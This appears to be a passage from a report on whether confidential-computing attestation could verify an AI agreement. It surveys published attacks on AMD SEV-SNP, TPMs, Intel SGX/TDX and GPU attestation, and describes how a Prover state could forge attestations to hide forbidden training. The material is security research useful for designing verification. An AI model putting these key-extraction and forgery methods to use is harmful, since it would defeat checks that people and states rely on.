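*One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren and Krachenfels, 2021) described an attack on AMD SEV that disturbed the processor's supply voltage during start-up. The attacker needed physical access to the chip, as well as a microcontroller costing about $30 and a programming device costing about $12. The attack worked on every processor generation that supported SEV at the time (Naples, Rome and Milan). Preparing the Milan machine took less than four hours. The attack then took an average of 46.5 minutes to succeed, compared with 13.5 minutes on Naples.

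The researchers obtained the old, unchanging SEV key of every processor they tested. They also extracted secrets from the Milan chip that let them compute its SEV-SNP key for every possible firmware version.

The versioned key failed because it depends on the firmware's version number, not on what the firmware does. AMD's signature over each firmware file and its number is the only link between the two. An attacker who gets past the signature check can run other code under any number, including the highest the format allows, and the chip will then supply the secrets for that number.

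A firmware update shuts out an attacker who captured only the key for an earlier version, but not one who has the chip secret, since every new key comes from that secret. Intel's renewal process has the same limit.

Even when the chip secret is safe, someone who captures the current firmware's secrets can also sign reports that appear to come from the same chip running earlier firmware. The keys for earlier versions are exposed because AMD wanted owners to be able to report an older version for compatibility. This matters for an agreement on AI, whose records might need to be reliable years later.

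Buhren and Krachenfels suggested deriving the key from a hash of the firmware instead of its version number, much as NVIDIA's H100 derives its attestation key from firmware measurements. An attacker's own code would then produce a key that matched no AMD certificate. But every update, even one unrelated to security, would change the key, and owners could no longer report an older version. AMD acknowledged the findings but gave the researchers no official statement. Because the attack targeted start-up code fixed in the chip, the researchers concluded that attestation was broken on all three generations.

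By 2026 an attacker no longer needed physical access. Shen and Qin's attack on Milan processors used only software. It assumed that the attacker administers the server and can replace its firmware with an older version, both of which any owner can do. Shen and Qin reported the first flaw to AMD on 6 January 2026, and AMD asked them to keep it confidential until 12 May. On 8 April they reported a second flaw, which exposed the root secret.

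AMD had mentioned the first flaw in a 2021 security bulletin without giving technical details, and nobody had publicly shown how to exploit it. A state laboratory could have worked them out at any time in the intervening years. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical introduction to the system, notes that AMD patched this first flaw. The patch may prevent new thefts on machines that cannot return to the old firmware, but a root secret already extracted remains usable.

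### BadRAM

In December 2024 researchers from Leuven, Lübeck and Birmingham published an attack that lets the host bypass SEV-SNP's memory protection without extracting the signing key. They tampered with a memory module so that it reported a false size to the processor. The equipment cost less than $10, according to Security Boulevard's *AMD Chip VM Memory Protections Broken by BadRAM* (2024).

According to heise online's *BadRAM*, an attacker could use this method to manipulate attestation and then make any change to a supposedly secure virtual machine. The chip would sign the measurement of the approved software while the virtual machine contained something else. On Intel's SGX and TDX, the same method revealed only patterns of writes to memory, not the data.

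AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* lists the Milan and Genoa families as affected and rates the severity as medium (5.3 out of 10). AMD describes three routes of attack: physical access, administrator access to a machine whose memory modules do not meet the requirements, and control over the mechanism that authorises BIOS updates. AMD recommended modules with locked configuration data and good physical security.

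AMD had released the firmware fix by 1 October 2024, about ten weeks before publication. An updated processor checks for the false addresses when it starts, and its attestation reports contain a flag showing that the check finished and found none. The University of Birmingham's *Flaw in computer memory leads to global security fixes* reassured the public that most cloud providers would have installed the update. A Prover decides what to install on its own machines, but a Verifier can use the flag to refuse reports from machines without the fix.

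### The flaw in the microcode check

An AMD chip should accept new microcode only if AMD has signed it, but Google's security team found that it could make processors accept its own. Solar Designer (2025), in *Re*, posted Google's advisory to a public mailing list on 4 February 2025, the day after Google disclosed the flaw. The attacker needed administrator rights on the host, outside any virtual machine, but not physical access to the hardware.

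The flaw arose because AMD checked the signatures with a function that is safe only while its key stays secret, and every chip of the affected designs had the same key. A later message from Solar Designer quotes Google's finding that this key was an example printed in a US government standard, and that AMD had reused it from Zen 1 until at least Zen 4.

Google demonstrated the flaw with a microcode change that made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4. To keep the demonstration harmless, the instruction also marked the result as invalid, so correctly written software would ignore it. According to Google, malicious microcode could compromise both workloads protected by SEV-SNP and a separate method that computers use to measure software after they have started.

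AMD received the report on 25 September 2024 and gave its customers a fix on 17 December. Public disclosure followed 131 days after the report, but the motherboard manufacturer Asus had already mentioned the fix on a download page in January. AMD rated the flaw as high severity in its security bulletin. It added Zen 5 to the affected products only on 7 April 2025, so for two months a Verifier who relied on the bulletin would have considered Turin servers safe.

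The fix replaced the faulty check and raised the SEV firmware version number to 24 on Milan and 23 on Genoa. The signing key depends on that number, so a checking service can require the new version and get cryptographic evidence of it, provided the chip secret is safe. Naples and Rome also received new microcode, but those chips cannot produce SEV-SNP reports, and a remote party has no comparable evidence that the owner installed the microcode. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (April 2026) warns that a complete fix still requires a BIOS upgrade from the computer's manufacturer and that an operating system update is not enough.

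Researchers have continued to find ways to make genuine AMD chips produce false reports. *RMPocalypse* showed in 2025 that an attacker could forge attestation values by corrupting SEV-SNP's record of memory ownership while the processor was setting it up. In 2026 Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked, an attack that also forged attestation reports, needed no physical access and worked every time.

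### What investigators could look for

If a Verifier comes to suspect a two-year-old attestation and the Prover had the chip's secret, there may be no server to examine, because an engineer could have written the report on a laptop. The signed paper titles from Berlin are a harmless example, since their signatures are valid even though no AMD firmware would have signed that text.

The chip identifier in the report helps if the Prover took the secret from a spare processor, because the identifier would not be on the Verifier's register, but not if the secret came from a registered chip that was then returned to service. Any physical evidence would be on the hardware used for the theft. Wiring for the 2021 attack might have left marks on a motherboard, but the owner could presumably move the processor to another one. Shen and Qin describe two ways of getting the secret, one of which permanently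 writes to the chip, so a laboratory might be able to find the change.

A false measurement gives investigators more evidence, since a particular chip had to sign it. If the Verifier recorded when it sent its nonce and when the reply arrived, investigators know which machine to examine and when it signed. They can then check that day's maintenance records and building entry logs, and question the people who were on duty.

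The machine itself may still contain evidence. The altered data in a BadRAM module presumably remain until somebody rewrites them. Malicious microcode is harder to find because, as TechSpot reported, it disappears when the machine loses power.

A Verifier can also use the version numbers and flags in old reports to tell whether a machine had the relevant fix when it signed, provided the Prover does not have the chip secret. After the microcode flaw was disclosed, for example, a Verifier could have set aside archived Milan reports with SEV firmware older than version 24 and continued to accept newer ones. But anyone who has the chip secret can sign a report with version 24 and a favorable flag, and researchers have published two ways of extracting that secret from Milan chips. A Verifier therefore could not safely sort Milan reports this way without other evidence.

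### AMD's position and the affected generations

AMD says SEV-SNP is not meant to resist physical attacks. It gave that reason in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) for declining to issue a fix for an attack on server memory, and again in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* for a follow-up attack by the BadRAM researchers. KU Leuven said the follow-up attack leaves no trace.

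AMD has been less consistent about other findings. It fixed BadRAM, which physical access was only one way to exploit, although ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data* reported that AMD disputed the claims. AMD stressed that an attacker using the microcode flaw would need administrator rights and would have to develop malicious microcode, according to TechTarget's *AMD, Google disclose Zen processor microcode vulnerability*. Neither condition is much of an obstacle for a Prover with its own engineers.

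The table gives the status of each generation for the three key-extraction studies and the two integrity flaws.

| Generation | Keys extracted | BadRAM | Microcode flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naples (Zen 1) | Unchanging SEV key, 2019 and 2021 | Not listed by AMD | Fix December 2024, not visible in a SEV-SNP report |
| Rome (Zen 2) | Unchanging SEV key, 2021 | Not listed by AMD | Fix December 2024, not visible in a SEV-SNP report |
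| Milan (Zen 3) | SEV-SNP keys for every version, 2021 and 2026 | Fix October 2024, visible in reports | Fix December 2024, visible in reports |
| Genoa family (Zen 4) | None in these studies | Fix October 2024, visible in reports | Fix December 2024, visible in reports |
| Turin (Zen 5) | None in these studies | Not listed by AMD | Fix planned for April 2025 |

The lack of documented leaks from Genoa and Turin chips is weak evidence that their secrets are safe. In August 2026 AMD published *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), about a physical attack that could let an outsider run code on the Secure Processor of Milan, Genoa and Turin chips. AMD does not say whether such code could reach the root secret. AMD credits Muyan Shen in the bulletin, but the finding is probably separate from the one in Shen and Qin's paper, because AMD released the fixes for its standard server chips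 in November and December 2025, before Shen and Qin reported their first flaw. Fixes for the embedded models followed between January and April 2026.

AMD said this attack was also outside the scope of SEV-SNP, but issued fixes as an additional precaution. On Milan, the update does not change the boot program's version number, so a checking service cannot use that number to identify updated machines. AMD refers instead to the flag it introduced for BadRAM.

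## TPMs: certified chips with weak keys, and Estonia's response

AMD also builds its Secure Processor into desktop and laptop chips, where it runs a TPM. TPMs are far more common than SGX or SEV. Almost every modern computer has one, and Windows 11 requires one. Many have a certificate from an independent testing laboratory, so their failures show how far a Verifier could rely on such a certificate.

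### What a TPM records and signs

A TPM's registers hold the running record of start-up measurements and return to zero only when the TPM resets. Malicious software that loads early therefore cannot remove its hash from the record. On a PC, registers 0 to 7 cover the start-up sequence. The TPM can sign the registers' contents in a quote. It can also lock a secret, such as a disk encryption key, and release it only if the registers hold the expected values.

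A TPM quote depends on two keys. The endorsement key identifies the TPM and lasts as long as the device does. *simTPM* (2019) describes it as an encryption key with credentials that let others recognize a genuine TPM. A separate attestation key, tied to the endorsement key, signs the quotes. Someone who stole the private endorsement key could pass off new attestation keys as the TPM's own.

A discrete TPM is a separate chip on the motherboard. It has some physical protection against tampering, but it communicates with the processor over exposed wiring, where researchers have intercepted secrets. A firmware TPM is a program that provides the same functions from a protected environment inside the processor package or chipset. It has no exposed wiring to tap, but it is only as safe as the environment that runs it. Neither design guarantees that its records are true. *faulTPM* (Jacob, Werling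 and colleagues, 2023) describes how Han and colleagues had earlier reset TPM registers and forged their values, which was possible partly because of an ambiguity in the TPM standard.

### ROCA: private keys computed from public ones

An RSA key pair starts from two secret prime numbers. Their product forms part of the public key, and the pair is secure only if nobody can recover the primes from that product. Generating large primes is slow on a small chip, so Infineon, a German chipmaker, used a shortcut in its cryptographic library that gave all the primes a common structure.

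*ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) showed that this structure let an outsider compute the private key from the public key, without access to the device. It estimated the computing cost at $40 to $80 for a 1024-bit key and $20,000 to $40,000 for a 2048-bit key. The work divides easily among processors, so an attacker with enough of them could finish in hours or days. Chips made as early as 2012 had the flaw.

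Ars Technica's *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed* (2017) soon reported that the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had suggested graphics cards might reduce the average cost of breaking a 2048-bit key to $2,000. This figure is lower partly because it covered only energy, while the earlier prices were for rented cloud computers.

A Verifier must have a TPM's public key to check its quotes, and with ROCA a forger needed only that key. The Verifier, or a third state that had seen the key, could therefore have produced false quotes in the Prover's name, and a Prover could plausibly have dismissed an incriminating record as a forgery. Any RSA attestation key that an affected TPM generated was vulnerable. Keys that a manufacturer had generated elsewhere and copied in would have been safe from this flaw, as would elliptic-curve keys, which use different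 mathematics.

The researchers told Infineon about the flaw at the beginning of February 2017 and agreed to wait eight months before going public. By the announcement on 16 October, Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu had released updates or guidance. New firmware lets a TPM generate sound keys, but owners still have to replace the old ones.

### TPM-FAIL: private keys from signing times

Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2019), in *TPM-FAIL*, found that some TPMs' signing time varied slightly with a secret number used in each signature. They could recover the private key by timing enough signatures. They tested eight computers and succeeded against Intel's firmware TPM and a discrete chip from STMicroelectronics. Infineon's chip also varied in its timing, but they found no way to exploit it. Only Nuvoton's chip took constant time for the main type of elliptic-curve signature.

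| Attacker's position | TPM | Signatures needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator of the machine | Intel firmware TPM | 1,248 | 4 minutes |
| Administrator of the machine | STMicroelectronics chip | 39,980 | 80 minutes |
| Ordinary user of the machine | Intel firmware TPM | 15,042 | 18 minutes |
| Remote client of a VPN server | Intel firmware TPM | 44,032 | About 5 hours |

The attack needed no special equipment and left the hardware untouched. The team also timed the command that Intel's TPM uses to issue quotes, and found that this type of signature leaked information about the key as well. A Prover that administers its own machines can request as many quotes as it likes, so it could have extracted the signing key from ordinary attestation traffic.

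Intel learned of the flaw on 1 February 2019, traced it to an outdated version of its cryptographic library, and released new firmware on 12 November. STMicroelectronics learned of it in May and supplied an updated product. In September the researchers confirmed that this product resisted their attacks.

### AMD's firmware TPM

The *faulTPM* team, which included Robert Buhren, used the 2021 voltage attack on AMD's Secure Processor against the TPM that runs on it. They extracted a secret unique to each chip and used it to decrypt everything the TPM had stored. The attack required two to three hours of physical access and equipment costing just under $200. Anyone with the secret could then read the TPM's contents again with a fresh copy of the motherboard's firmware memory and about 15 minutes of work.

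The researchers demonstrated the result by unlocking a drive encrypted with Microsoft's BitLocker in its default mode, which relies on the TPM alone. They did not forge an attestation, but they could extract any key the TPM held, which would include attestation keys. They could also modify the TPM's stored data.

Jacob and colleagues confirmed the attack on three systems with AMD's Zen 2 and Zen 3 Ryzen processors for personal computers. AMD had patched an earlier programming error in the firmware TPM, but this weakness had no effective remedy on existing chips because fixing it would require changing the hardware or the permanent start-up code. A new method of deriving the storage keys would not help, since the attackers could reach every secret available to the firmware. Jacob and colleagues recommended discrete TPMs for keys that must never leave the device, because they knew of no attack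 that had exposed a discrete TPM's complete contents.

### What the certificates covered

Infineon's smart card chip, its TPM, and the STMicroelectronics TPM had all passed evaluation under the Common Criteria, the main international standard for certifying security products. According to *Failure Modes in Common Criteria Product Evaluation* (2026), whose author has carried out such evaluations, an accredited laboratory checks the product against a defined set of security requirements, a national body reviews the laboratory's work, and more than thirty countries recognize the certificate. The evaluation assurance level (EAL) indicates how thorough the examination was. Infineon's smart card chip had EAL 5+ and its TPM EAL 4+, according to *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017), an article by the security company RSA. The STMicroelectronics TPM also had EAL 4+.

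The STMicroelectronics chip leaked its key through timing even though the protection profile, the document that lists what a TPM must withstand, explicitly included timing attacks. The requirements were therefore not at fault. Moghimi and colleagues had no inside knowledge of the chip's design, but they wrote software to time it precisely and collected tens of thousands of signatures. Perhaps the evaluation laboratory missed the leak because it measured less precisely or took fewer samples. The researchers concluded more broadly that evaluation should keep evolving because attack methods develop quickly.

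ROCA was a less obvious flaw. It did not depend on a faulty random number generator, so the generator could have passed a test while every RSA key remained weak. Nemec's team found a pattern in the keys by statistically analyzing a large number of them exported from smart cards, without taking apart a chip or its software. An evaluator could have done the same, but only by testing the keys themselves. Once researchers knew the pattern, a simple program could recognize an affected key almost without error.

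A certificate also covers a particular product, while its components may be used in many others. *Chain of trust* (2024) found that over 10 percent of all Common Criteria products depended on the security functions of a dozen chips. Tracing the effects of a flaw is difficult because, as *sec-certs* (2023) notes, the certification documents are largely unstructured and the relationships between products are unclear. A Verifier could therefore have a valid certificate for every machine on its register without knowing which ones share a defective component.

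For an AI agreement, a certificate is useful evidence that someone competent looked for known weaknesses. It doesn't show whether the Prover has since attacked the individual chip, and such an attack can take very little time, as with AMD's firmware TPM.

### Estonia's identity cards

Estonia, whose state identity card contains an Infineon chip, was the largest public test of how to respond to weak keys. Residents use the card to log in to public and private services and to sign documents with the same legal force as a handwritten signature. The chip was supposed to generate the private keys itself and never release them.

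Infineon had known about the flaw since February 2017, but Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) learned of it from the researchers on 30 August. RIA warned the public on 5 September. In *Possible Security Vulnerability Detected in the Estonian ID-card Chip* (2017), it put the number of affected cards at almost 750,000, all issued since October 2014, and called the risk theoretical. The authorities closed the public database of card keys because a forger would need those keys to begin an attack. This slowed anyone who did not yet have the keys, but people who had already copied them still had their copies.

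The cards kept working for another two months. *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification* (Valtna-Dvořák, 2020) explains that the state did not revoke them at once because that would have disrupted health records, tax services, financial transactions and government document exchange. The e-Governance Academy reported that online voting in the October local elections went ahead. Even on 16 October, when the researchers announced their findings, the police said they saw no reason to suspend the certificates (RIA, *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card*, 2017).

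The Estonian authorities changed their minds within three weeks. On 2 November the cabinet agreed to block the certificates at midnight the following day, and the police suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards. In a statement published by id.ee (2017), the government said the authorities had assessed that the threat "has become real". The flaw affected cards and computers around the world, which had brought it to the attention of international criminal networks. The government knew of no identity theft. It acted, 65 days after the first private warning, because there had been a change in who might attempt an attack and how easily.

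#### Replacing the keys

*Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, by Cybernetica, a company that worked on the solution, estimates that replacing the cards physically would have taken at least a year. The chip could not generate longer RSA keys, but it could generate elliptic-curve keys, and its code for doing so was sound. The engineers therefore wrote an update that made each card create a new elliptic-curve key pair, for which the state issued a new certificate. Cardholders could update their cards at home with a card reader or at a police service point.

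RIA released the update on 25 October, and general renewal began on 31 October. Too many people tried to renew at once, and the system ran into technical problems. For the first three days after the suspension, the authorities reserved renewal for about 35,000 people who needed the card for their work, such as doctors and justice officials. RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) reported 327,000 updated cards by 8 December. By the end of March 2018 the total was 494,000, or 95 percent of the cards that people used electronically, according to RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018). On 1 April the state permanently revoked the certificates of the almost 300,000 remaining cards.

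The renewed and revoked cards add up to nearly 800,000, which matches RIA's later estimate of all affected cards. Fewer cards were suspended, presumably because some owners had already updated theirs.

Suspending the certificates made this gradual repair easier. RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) contrasts this approach with that of other countries, which revoked their affected certificates outright. RIA also acknowledged that Estonia would have suffered much more if the card had not contained a second cryptographic library. The official channels and the vendors had both failed to provide the warning RIA expected.

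#### Signatures already made

Estonia did not cancel signatures made with the weak keys. RIA declared in its first warning that all card operations were still valid, and Postimees' *Criminals could have theoretically made digital clones* reported Prime Minister Jüri Ratas's assurance that Estonian signatures would remain valid throughout the EU.

The technical argument for this relied on time-stamps. A separate service had confirmed a time by which each legally binding signature existed, so Cybernetica argued that a signer could show it predated public knowledge of the flaw. Mets and Parsovs (2019) explain in *Time of signing in the Estonian digital signature scheme* that a time-stamp proves only that a signature existed before a certain time, not when the person signed. That is enough to show that a signature came before a break, although the cut-off date is a matter for the rules on judging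 old records.

Estonia's cut-off was generous. The flaw had been in the cards since 2014, and a laboratory that discovered it privately could have forged signatures and had them time-stamped well before the researchers went public. Estonia also kept accepting new signatures between September and November, when it knew of the weakness. This was a reasonable risk for contracts and tax returns, since breaking each signer's key would have been expensive and the victim might well have objected. A state suspected of breaking an AI agreement has more money and more to gain from a single false record, and nobody on its side will object if it forges its own attestations.

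In April 2018 RIA still knew of no misuse, but a signature made with a computed key is mathematically the same as a genuine one. According to the University of Tartu, Arnis Parsovs found in his doctoral research that incidents involving Estonian identity documents had not been sufficiently investigated.

In a case unrelated to ROCA, the authorities accused the card manufacturer of generating some private keys outside the chip, where it could have kept copies. The manufacturer denied breaking the rules. About 74,000 cards had been affected, and the state cancelled the certificates of the 12,500 that were still valid. According to id.ee's *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards*, the state again declared all earlier signatures valid, including votes in elections.

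### One device or all of them

A flaw in key generation raises doubts about every affected device at once. After ROCA, RIA estimated that at least a billion chips worldwide contained the faulty code, including those in passports, access cards, computers and Estonian identity cards. A Verifier whose register consisted of such chips would have had to question all their attestations, even if the Prover had never touched the hardware.

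A weak key has not necessarily been stolen. At $20,000 each, computing one private key for each of Estonia's 760,000 suspended cards would have cost about $15 billion, so a forger would have had to choose targets, and an outsider could not have known which ones. Anyone could test a public key to learn whether it was weak, so a Verifier could have sorted its records into affected and unaffected ones without visiting a data center.

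By contrast, a physical attack like the one on AMD's firmware TPM extracts one chip's secret at a time, and that secret reveals nothing about the key in the next machine. This limits the damage when a traveler loses a laptop. But a Prover has all its machines at hand, and at three hours each, one engineer could extract the secrets from a thousand comparable chips in about a year and a half. The public keys would not change, so the Verifier could not identify the compromised chips by testing the keys.

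TPM-FAIL lies between these extremes. Every TPM of an affected model had the weakness, but an attacker had to collect signatures from each one separately. The attack needed only software, so a Prover could have automated it across a whole data center. The firmware update would not have protected any key already taken.

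## The 2025 attacks on server memory and what they mean for GPUs

A server's main memory is vulnerable in the same way as a discrete TPM, because data travels between it and the processor over wires that the machine's owner can reach. TEEs encrypt this data. In September and October 2025 researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that got around the encryption with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and the motherboard. WireTap and TEE.fail extracted Intel keys that can be used to forge attestations. TEE.fail also defeated checks that rely on NVIDIA's GPU attestation, without breaking into a GPU.

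Intel could address Foreshadow and ÆPIC Leak with new microcode, but the 2025 attacks exploit a design decision that it cannot reverse on chips it has already sold.

### Protection traded for capacity

The first version of SGX encrypted memory and could also detect whether someone had altered the stored data or put back an older copy, which engineers call a replay. To do this, the processor kept a tree of counters and check values, which it had to fetch along with the data. Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, an Intel paper that first appeared in March 2021, explain why the tree did not suit servers. Each added level multiplied the amount of protected memory by eight, but the tree itself took up memory, and fetching it slowed down programs that used SGX heavily. Meanwhile, cloud customers had begun to put whole applications into enclaves.

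Intel therefore dropped the tree from its server chips. Encryption then added only a small delay to each memory access, and the limit on protected memory rose from 512 MB to 1 TB, according to Chuang, Seto and colleagues in *TEE.fail*. Intel added other checks to stop malicious software from exploiting the change. However, a comparison by Johnson and colleagues shows no protection from tampering or replay by an attacker with hardware on the memory wiring.

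The memory encryption keeps data secret from a physical attacker who sees the encrypted form once, but not from one who can watch as the data change. This is because the encryption is deterministic, so the same data encrypted with the same key at the same address always produce the same result. An observer can therefore recognize repetitions and gradually learn what data they represent.

Intel had published the weakness four and a half years before the three attacks. The danger may have seemed remote because the equipment was expensive. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for a device that can observe server memory. They built theirs for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, with tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

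### The three attacks

Battering RAM came from the group behind BadRAM. KU Leuven put the cost of the hardware, an interposer, at less than 50 euros. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker needs only brief physical access, which might be available to a data center technician or to someone who handles the memory modules during manufacture or shipping. The attack gave plaintext access to any SGX-protected memory. It also broke SEV's attestation on fully patched AMD systems, which would include machines with AMD's fix for BadRAM. The interposer worked only with DDR4, the older of the two current generations of server memory, though the researchers thought a more advanced one might work with DDR5.

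On AMD machines this was a loss of integrity, since a genuine chip signed a false statement. The published accounts do not describe a stolen attestation key. The distinction between a false statement and a stolen key matters less on Intel machines, because an attacker who can read all SGX memory could presumably also read the signing keys of Intel's own enclaves.

WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, obtained an attestation key from SGX on servers with DDR4 memory. An attacker with such a key can forge enclave reports, as eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* explains. The Hacker News (2025) named four blockchain projects that rely on SGX, including Secret Network, where an attacker could have revealed confidential transactions or collected rewards dishonestly. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, prices the interposers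 in Battering RAM and WireTap at $50 to $1,000, which would put WireTap's near the upper end.

TEE.fail extended WireTap to DDR5 memory, and so to current products. Chuang and colleagues tested the attack on fifth-generation Intel Xeon servers and on AMD's Zen 5. The attacker needs physical access and control of the operating system, both of which a server's owner has. They extracted the certified machine key, which is used to certify the machine's attestation keys, from a fully updated Intel server. They could then create their own attestation keys, certify them, and sign any SGX or TDX statement. A verification service that required every available update would still have accepted these forged statements.

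TEE.fail had a narrower result on AMD. It extracted signing keys that OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, was using inside a protected virtual machine. Those keys belonged to the customer's software. TEE.fail did not obtain AMD's attestation key, which stays in the Secure Processor. Zen 5 processors can hide a virtual machine's encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but not from someone who reads the memory bus directly.

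| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 30 September 2025 | October 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Products | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Reported equipment cost | Under 50 euros | Up to $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Access | Brief physical access, with administrator rights | Physical access | Physical access and control of the operating system |
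| Result | Readable SGX memory; false AMD attestations | Forged SGX attestations | Forged SGX and TDX attestations; customers' keys on AMD |
| Attestation or certification key taken | None reported | Yes, Intel | Yes, Intel; none from AMD |

Chuang and colleagues also tested TEE.fail on services in use. On BuilderNet, a part of the Ethereum blockchain system that uses TDX, a dishonest operator could have traded ahead of users without detection. On Secret Network, they obtained the master key, as van Schaik's team had done three years earlier. This time they took what they needed from the application's enclave, not Intel's attestation enclaves, so Intel could not solve the problem just by hardening its own enclaves.

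### What the vendors promise

Intel said that WireTap lay outside its threat model, the list of attacks a product is meant to withstand, because the attacker has direct access to the hardware. The Hacker News reported that, instead of a patch, Intel recommended running servers in secure buildings and using cloud providers with independent physical security. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that position for the later attack and lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as the affected DDR5 platforms. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update could change the memory encryption.

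AMD took the same line and plans no fix for Battering RAM or TEE.fail.

NVIDIA promises more protection against physical attacks. In the company white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, published two months before TEE.fail, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) include "basic physical attacks" among the threats that confidential computing should resist, and exclude only sophisticated ones. They write that interposers on memory and on PCIe, the connection between processor and GPU, must not be able to leak data or code.

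NVIDIA can keep this promise on PCIe. Its encryption adds a value that changes with every message, so identical data look different each time they are sent, and the receiver detects altered or repeated messages. The white paper calls it "unacceptable" for identical messages to produce identical encrypted data, since an attacker could learn from them. Yet data in the server's main memory depend on the CPU vendor's encryption, which has this property. NVIDIA's stated goal therefore covers an attack that Intel and AMD exclude, on memory that only they can protect. NVIDIA does not appear to have published its own advisory on TEE.fail.

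Excluding physical attacks makes sense for cloud customers. A company that rents a server has reason to worry about other tenants, remote intruders, and administrators who work over the network, none of whom can attach a circuit board to a memory module. The provider controls who enters the building and would lose customers if its staff stole from them. Restoring the old protection would slow every customer's programs and reduce usable memory to stop an attack that few are likely to face. Customers who worry about a dishonest technician can follow Intel's advice and choose a provider with better security.

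This reasoning doesn't apply to a Verifier. The guards at the data center work for the Prover and keep the Verifier out. The Prover can attach anything to its own machines for as long as it likes, and the equipment for these attacks costs less than one of the servers. Intel's advice amounts to trusting the operator, whose honesty is in question.

Blockchain projects faced a similar problem, because many admit any machine that passes attestation, wherever it is, and its owner may profit from cheating. After TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues report, several projects began to require proof that a machine is in a recognized cloud data center, or to admit only specific processors known to be in secure places. An AI agreement could use both methods, but each has a limitation. A cloud company subject to the Prover's laws would not be a reliable source for a machine's location. A list of processors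 helps only if someone other than the Prover can vouch for their physical security, which again requires inspection.

### How a GPU attests

The interposers do not reach a GPU's own memory. On NVIDIA's data center chips, this memory sits inside the same package as the processor, with no socket in between. Gu and colleagues judge that opening the package to probe the memory would be difficult and would probably destroy the chip. The 2025 attacks still affect GPUs because a GPU's attestation has to be read together with one from the CPU.

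GPU attestation begins with an identity key that NVIDIA fuses into each chip. On the H100, only a small security processor inside the GPU can use this key. When the GPU starts, it checks that NVIDIA has signed each piece of firmware before running it, including firmware supplied by the driver on the host computer. The owner can load different firmware files onto the board, but the GPU should refuse any that NVIDIA did not sign.

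Next, the driver inside the protected virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU agree on a secret from which they derive the keys for their traffic. The GPU signs its report, and a checking service examines it alongside the CPU's attestation. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes an NVIDIA service that compares both with approved values. The owner of a model can safely send its decryption key only after this check, which NVIDIA says typically happens once, at start-up.

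The GPU's attestation report covers the driver and the GPU's own firmware and configuration, and shows that a genuine NVIDIA chip is in confidential mode. The CPU's attestation identifies the virtual machine, where the customer's code and data start out before they go to the GPU. A Verifier who wants to know what software controlled a training run therefore needs the CPU's attestation. For this reason, *C8s* (2026), a design for running cloud software on such machines, calls the CPU the trust anchor of the combined attestation.

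The virtual machine also has full authority to configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues therefore conclude that compromising the virtual machine effectively undermines the GPU's protection too, even if the GPU works as NVIDIA intended.

### A genuine report from another computer

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the consequence on dstack, a toolkit from the Phala Network project for running software under TDX. They used the stolen Intel key to sign a false TDX quote and presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications built on dstack, a host for programming notebooks and a chat interface for a language model, accepted the combination even though the work ran without TEE protection.

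A real GPU had signed the report, and everything in it was true of that GPU, so the researchers did not need to forge anything from NVIDIA.

Suppose a Prover runs forbidden training on an unprotected cluster and keeps one correctly configured GPU server in another room. When the Verifier sends a nonce, that server's GPU signs it, and the Prover forges a TDX quote stating that approved software is running in a protected virtual machine attached to that GPU. Because the nonce is fresh, both certificate chains are valid, and every measurement matches, the Verifier would accept the evidence even though no such virtual machine exists.

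This is possible because the CPU's statement is false and nothing reliably connects it to the GPU's. To fix the second fault, the virtual machine can collect the GPU's report over its own encrypted connection and include a hash of it in the data that the CPU signs. *C8s* similarly puts the GPU's evidence into a combined report for the whole server. This should stop an operator with uncompromised hardware from pairing a genuine CPU quote with a GPU somewhere else.

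Someone who holds the Intel machine key can write the whole CPU quote and insert the hash of any GPU report. The link between the quote and the GPU report is therefore only as trustworthy as the CPU's signature.

The GPU report keeps some value even then. Because it contains the Verifier's nonce, it shows that a particular GPU was running, with firmware NVIDIA approves, after the Verifier sent the request. A Verifier with a register of chips could use these reports to confirm that the Prover still has a registered GPU, if the GPU's own key is safe. But the report does not show where the chip was or what it had been computing.

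### Whether anyone has extracted a GPU key

As of early December 2026, there is no known public report of anyone extracting an attestation key from an NVIDIA GPU. The dstack demonstration did not require an extracted key. Gu and colleagues list attacks on NVIDIA GPUs that include electromagnetic leaks, leaks through shared caches, and weaknesses in the separation between users of one chip, but they describe none of them as yielding the fused key.

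This is only modest evidence that the keys are safe. NVIDIA's confidential computing is much younger than SGX or SEV, and most of its firmware is closed, so Gu and colleagues had to infer what several of the GPU's internal processors do from patents and intercepted traffic. Researchers also have less reason to attack the GPU directly, because GPU attestation is easier to defeat through the CPU, as TEE.fail showed.

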